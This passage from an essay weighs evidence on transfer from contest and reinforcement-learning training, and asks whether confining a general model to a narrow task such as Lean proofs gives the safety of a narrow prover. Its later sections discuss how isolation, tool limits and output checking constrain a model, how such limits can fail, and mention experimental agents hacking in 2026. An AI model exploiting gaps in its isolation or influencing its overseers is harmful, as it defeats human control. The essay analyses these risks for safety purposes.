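| None | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 11.6 | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and games, with a reward for each good move | 16.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 |

Mathematics training improved the model's performance on the household tasks, but it still failed nearly nine out of ten. In the store, it earned more partial credit but did not complete more purchases. It may have learned to follow instructions more closely, or to format its actions correctly, without learning to carry a task through to the end. Adding games such as Sokoban and Minesweeper to the training helped more, but exact success in the store stayed near 1%.

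Training on actions doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of tasks either. Yuan and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning to train another model, Qwen3-8B, on customer service for airlines and shops. Its success rate rose from 26.1% to 34.8% on new airline tasks but fell from 20.2% to 13.5% on telephone-company tasks, which it hadn't practiced.

Transfer is more reliable when the new work resembles the training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a general model already adapted for programming, on 1,700 tasks that involved changing real software or working in a terminal. Its scores on six outside tests rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, including on tests with unfamiliar harnesses. On a test of very long software projects, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1 before the training.

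*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the developers trained an early version of the model on hard reasoning problems without examples of tool use, then gave it and a Qwen model the same introductory training as agents. The early version did substantially worse than Qwen on most agent tests. Adding tool-use examples to its earlier training closed much of the gap. The comparison with Qwen is weak evidence because the models differed in other ways, but the improvement suggests that good reasoning wasn't enough to do well on these tests.

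A strategy can also fail on harder versions of the task where the model learned it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model short programs and asked which inputs would produce a given output. Suppose a program replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, then reverses the string, and the output is 31. Working backward, the string was 13 before the reversal, so the first input digit was 1 or 6 and the second was 3 or 8. This leaves four possible inputs, whereas brute force would mean trying all 100 two-digit strings.

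After training, the model worked backward in 85% of its answers on programs it hadn't seen, and about 90% of its solutions were correct. On three of four harder sets, it worked backward less than half the time and often tried inputs one after another until it reached its length limit. On the hardest set, where the input and output differed in length, its accuracy fell to 6%. Pang and Wang largely restored the backward strategy by mixing in problems with only one solution.

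A strategy that a model learned in contests may fail in an unfamiliar setting, so an olympiad medal is poor evidence that the model can plan well in the real world. But a modest change in the training data can fix this weakness, so developers and regulators shouldn't count on it lasting.

The controlled mathematics experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The systems that won contests are probably much larger, and transfer could be stronger in them. The available evidence, though, suggests that contest training helps a model somewhat with tasks that require taking actions, but less than practice on such tasks does. OpenAI's and Google's models have had both kinds of training, in proportions the companies don't disclose.

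### Narrow construction and narrow use

AlphaProof and GPT-5.6 Sol can each take a theorem in Lean and return a proof. AlphaProof itself is narrow, because its training and actions all concern formal mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, but an operator could confine it to a narrow use with a prompt that sets one theorem, a one-hour limit, and Lean as the only tool. If this arrangement were as safe as AlphaProof, it would matter much less that specialized provers are losing their lead.

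The prompt contributes the least. It sets a task without changing the model's other abilities, and the next user can write a different prompt.

Restricting the model's tools is much more effective. Without a network connection, even an excellent planner can't send a message or rent a server. It can still influence whoever reads its output, which was Bostrom's worry about oracles, but in mathematics the operator can limit that influence too. The operator can discard the model's explanations, run Lean on the proof and keep only the fact that the theorem holds. A general model used this way has hardly more influence than AlphaProof.

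This works because Lean checks the proof in place of a human reader. If a company asks the same model for a business plan, someone has to read the plan and act on it, and no program can check that it contains nothing harmful. Limiting the model to a narrow use then offers little of the protection it offered in mathematics. Yudkowsky made this objection to having humans relay a planner's output.

A time limit restricts how much the model can search in one session, and it may prevent plans that take weeks to carry out. Harnesses weaken this limit, because saved notes like AutoFyn's let many short sessions add up to one long project.

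All these limits depend on software and people outside the model, and the hacking by OpenAI's experimental agents in 2026 shows that such limits can fail. If the isolation around a general model fails, the model may be able to exploit the gap. A prover that had learned only Lean probably could not, so its narrow training would serve as a second safeguard.

Training a general model until it forgot everything else would give a developer much less assurance of that second layer than never teaching the model those other skills. Imitation causes a good deal of forgetting as an accidental side effect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training on worked mathematics solutions cut Qwen's tool-use score from 30.9 to 4.1. But the same model scored zero on two other tests, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form and may not have lost the underlying knowledge. A user who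 can retrain the model might recover the missing skills with little effort.

A general model confined to a narrow use therefore keeps most of the safety benefit when it is well isolated and a reliable program checks its output. It loses much of that benefit when people must act on its advice or when it needs broad access to tools. Confinement also doesn't help anyone who hoped to avoid building general models, since someone has to build one before an operator can confine it.

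### Which premise survives

The argument from narrow systems has a technical premise, that hard problems can be solved without open-ended planning, and a commercial one, that developers will therefore choose systems that don't plan.

The technical premise still holds for problems with a clear goal and a dependable way to check the answer. AlphaProof is good evidence for it, because it solved the hardest problem of the 2024 IMO while choosing only Lean tactics. The general models' victories also support it, since the rules gave them nothing to plan beyond the problem. Neither result shows whether the premise holds for running a laboratory or a company, where the goal lies in the outside world.

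The commercial premise is much weaker than the technical one. Google and OpenAI both replaced their 2024 contest systems with models built for wider use, and any transfer from mathematics to programming or science adds to their cost advantage. A developer could fully accept the technical premise and still build a general planner, because many customers want help with goals that no theorem prover can reach.
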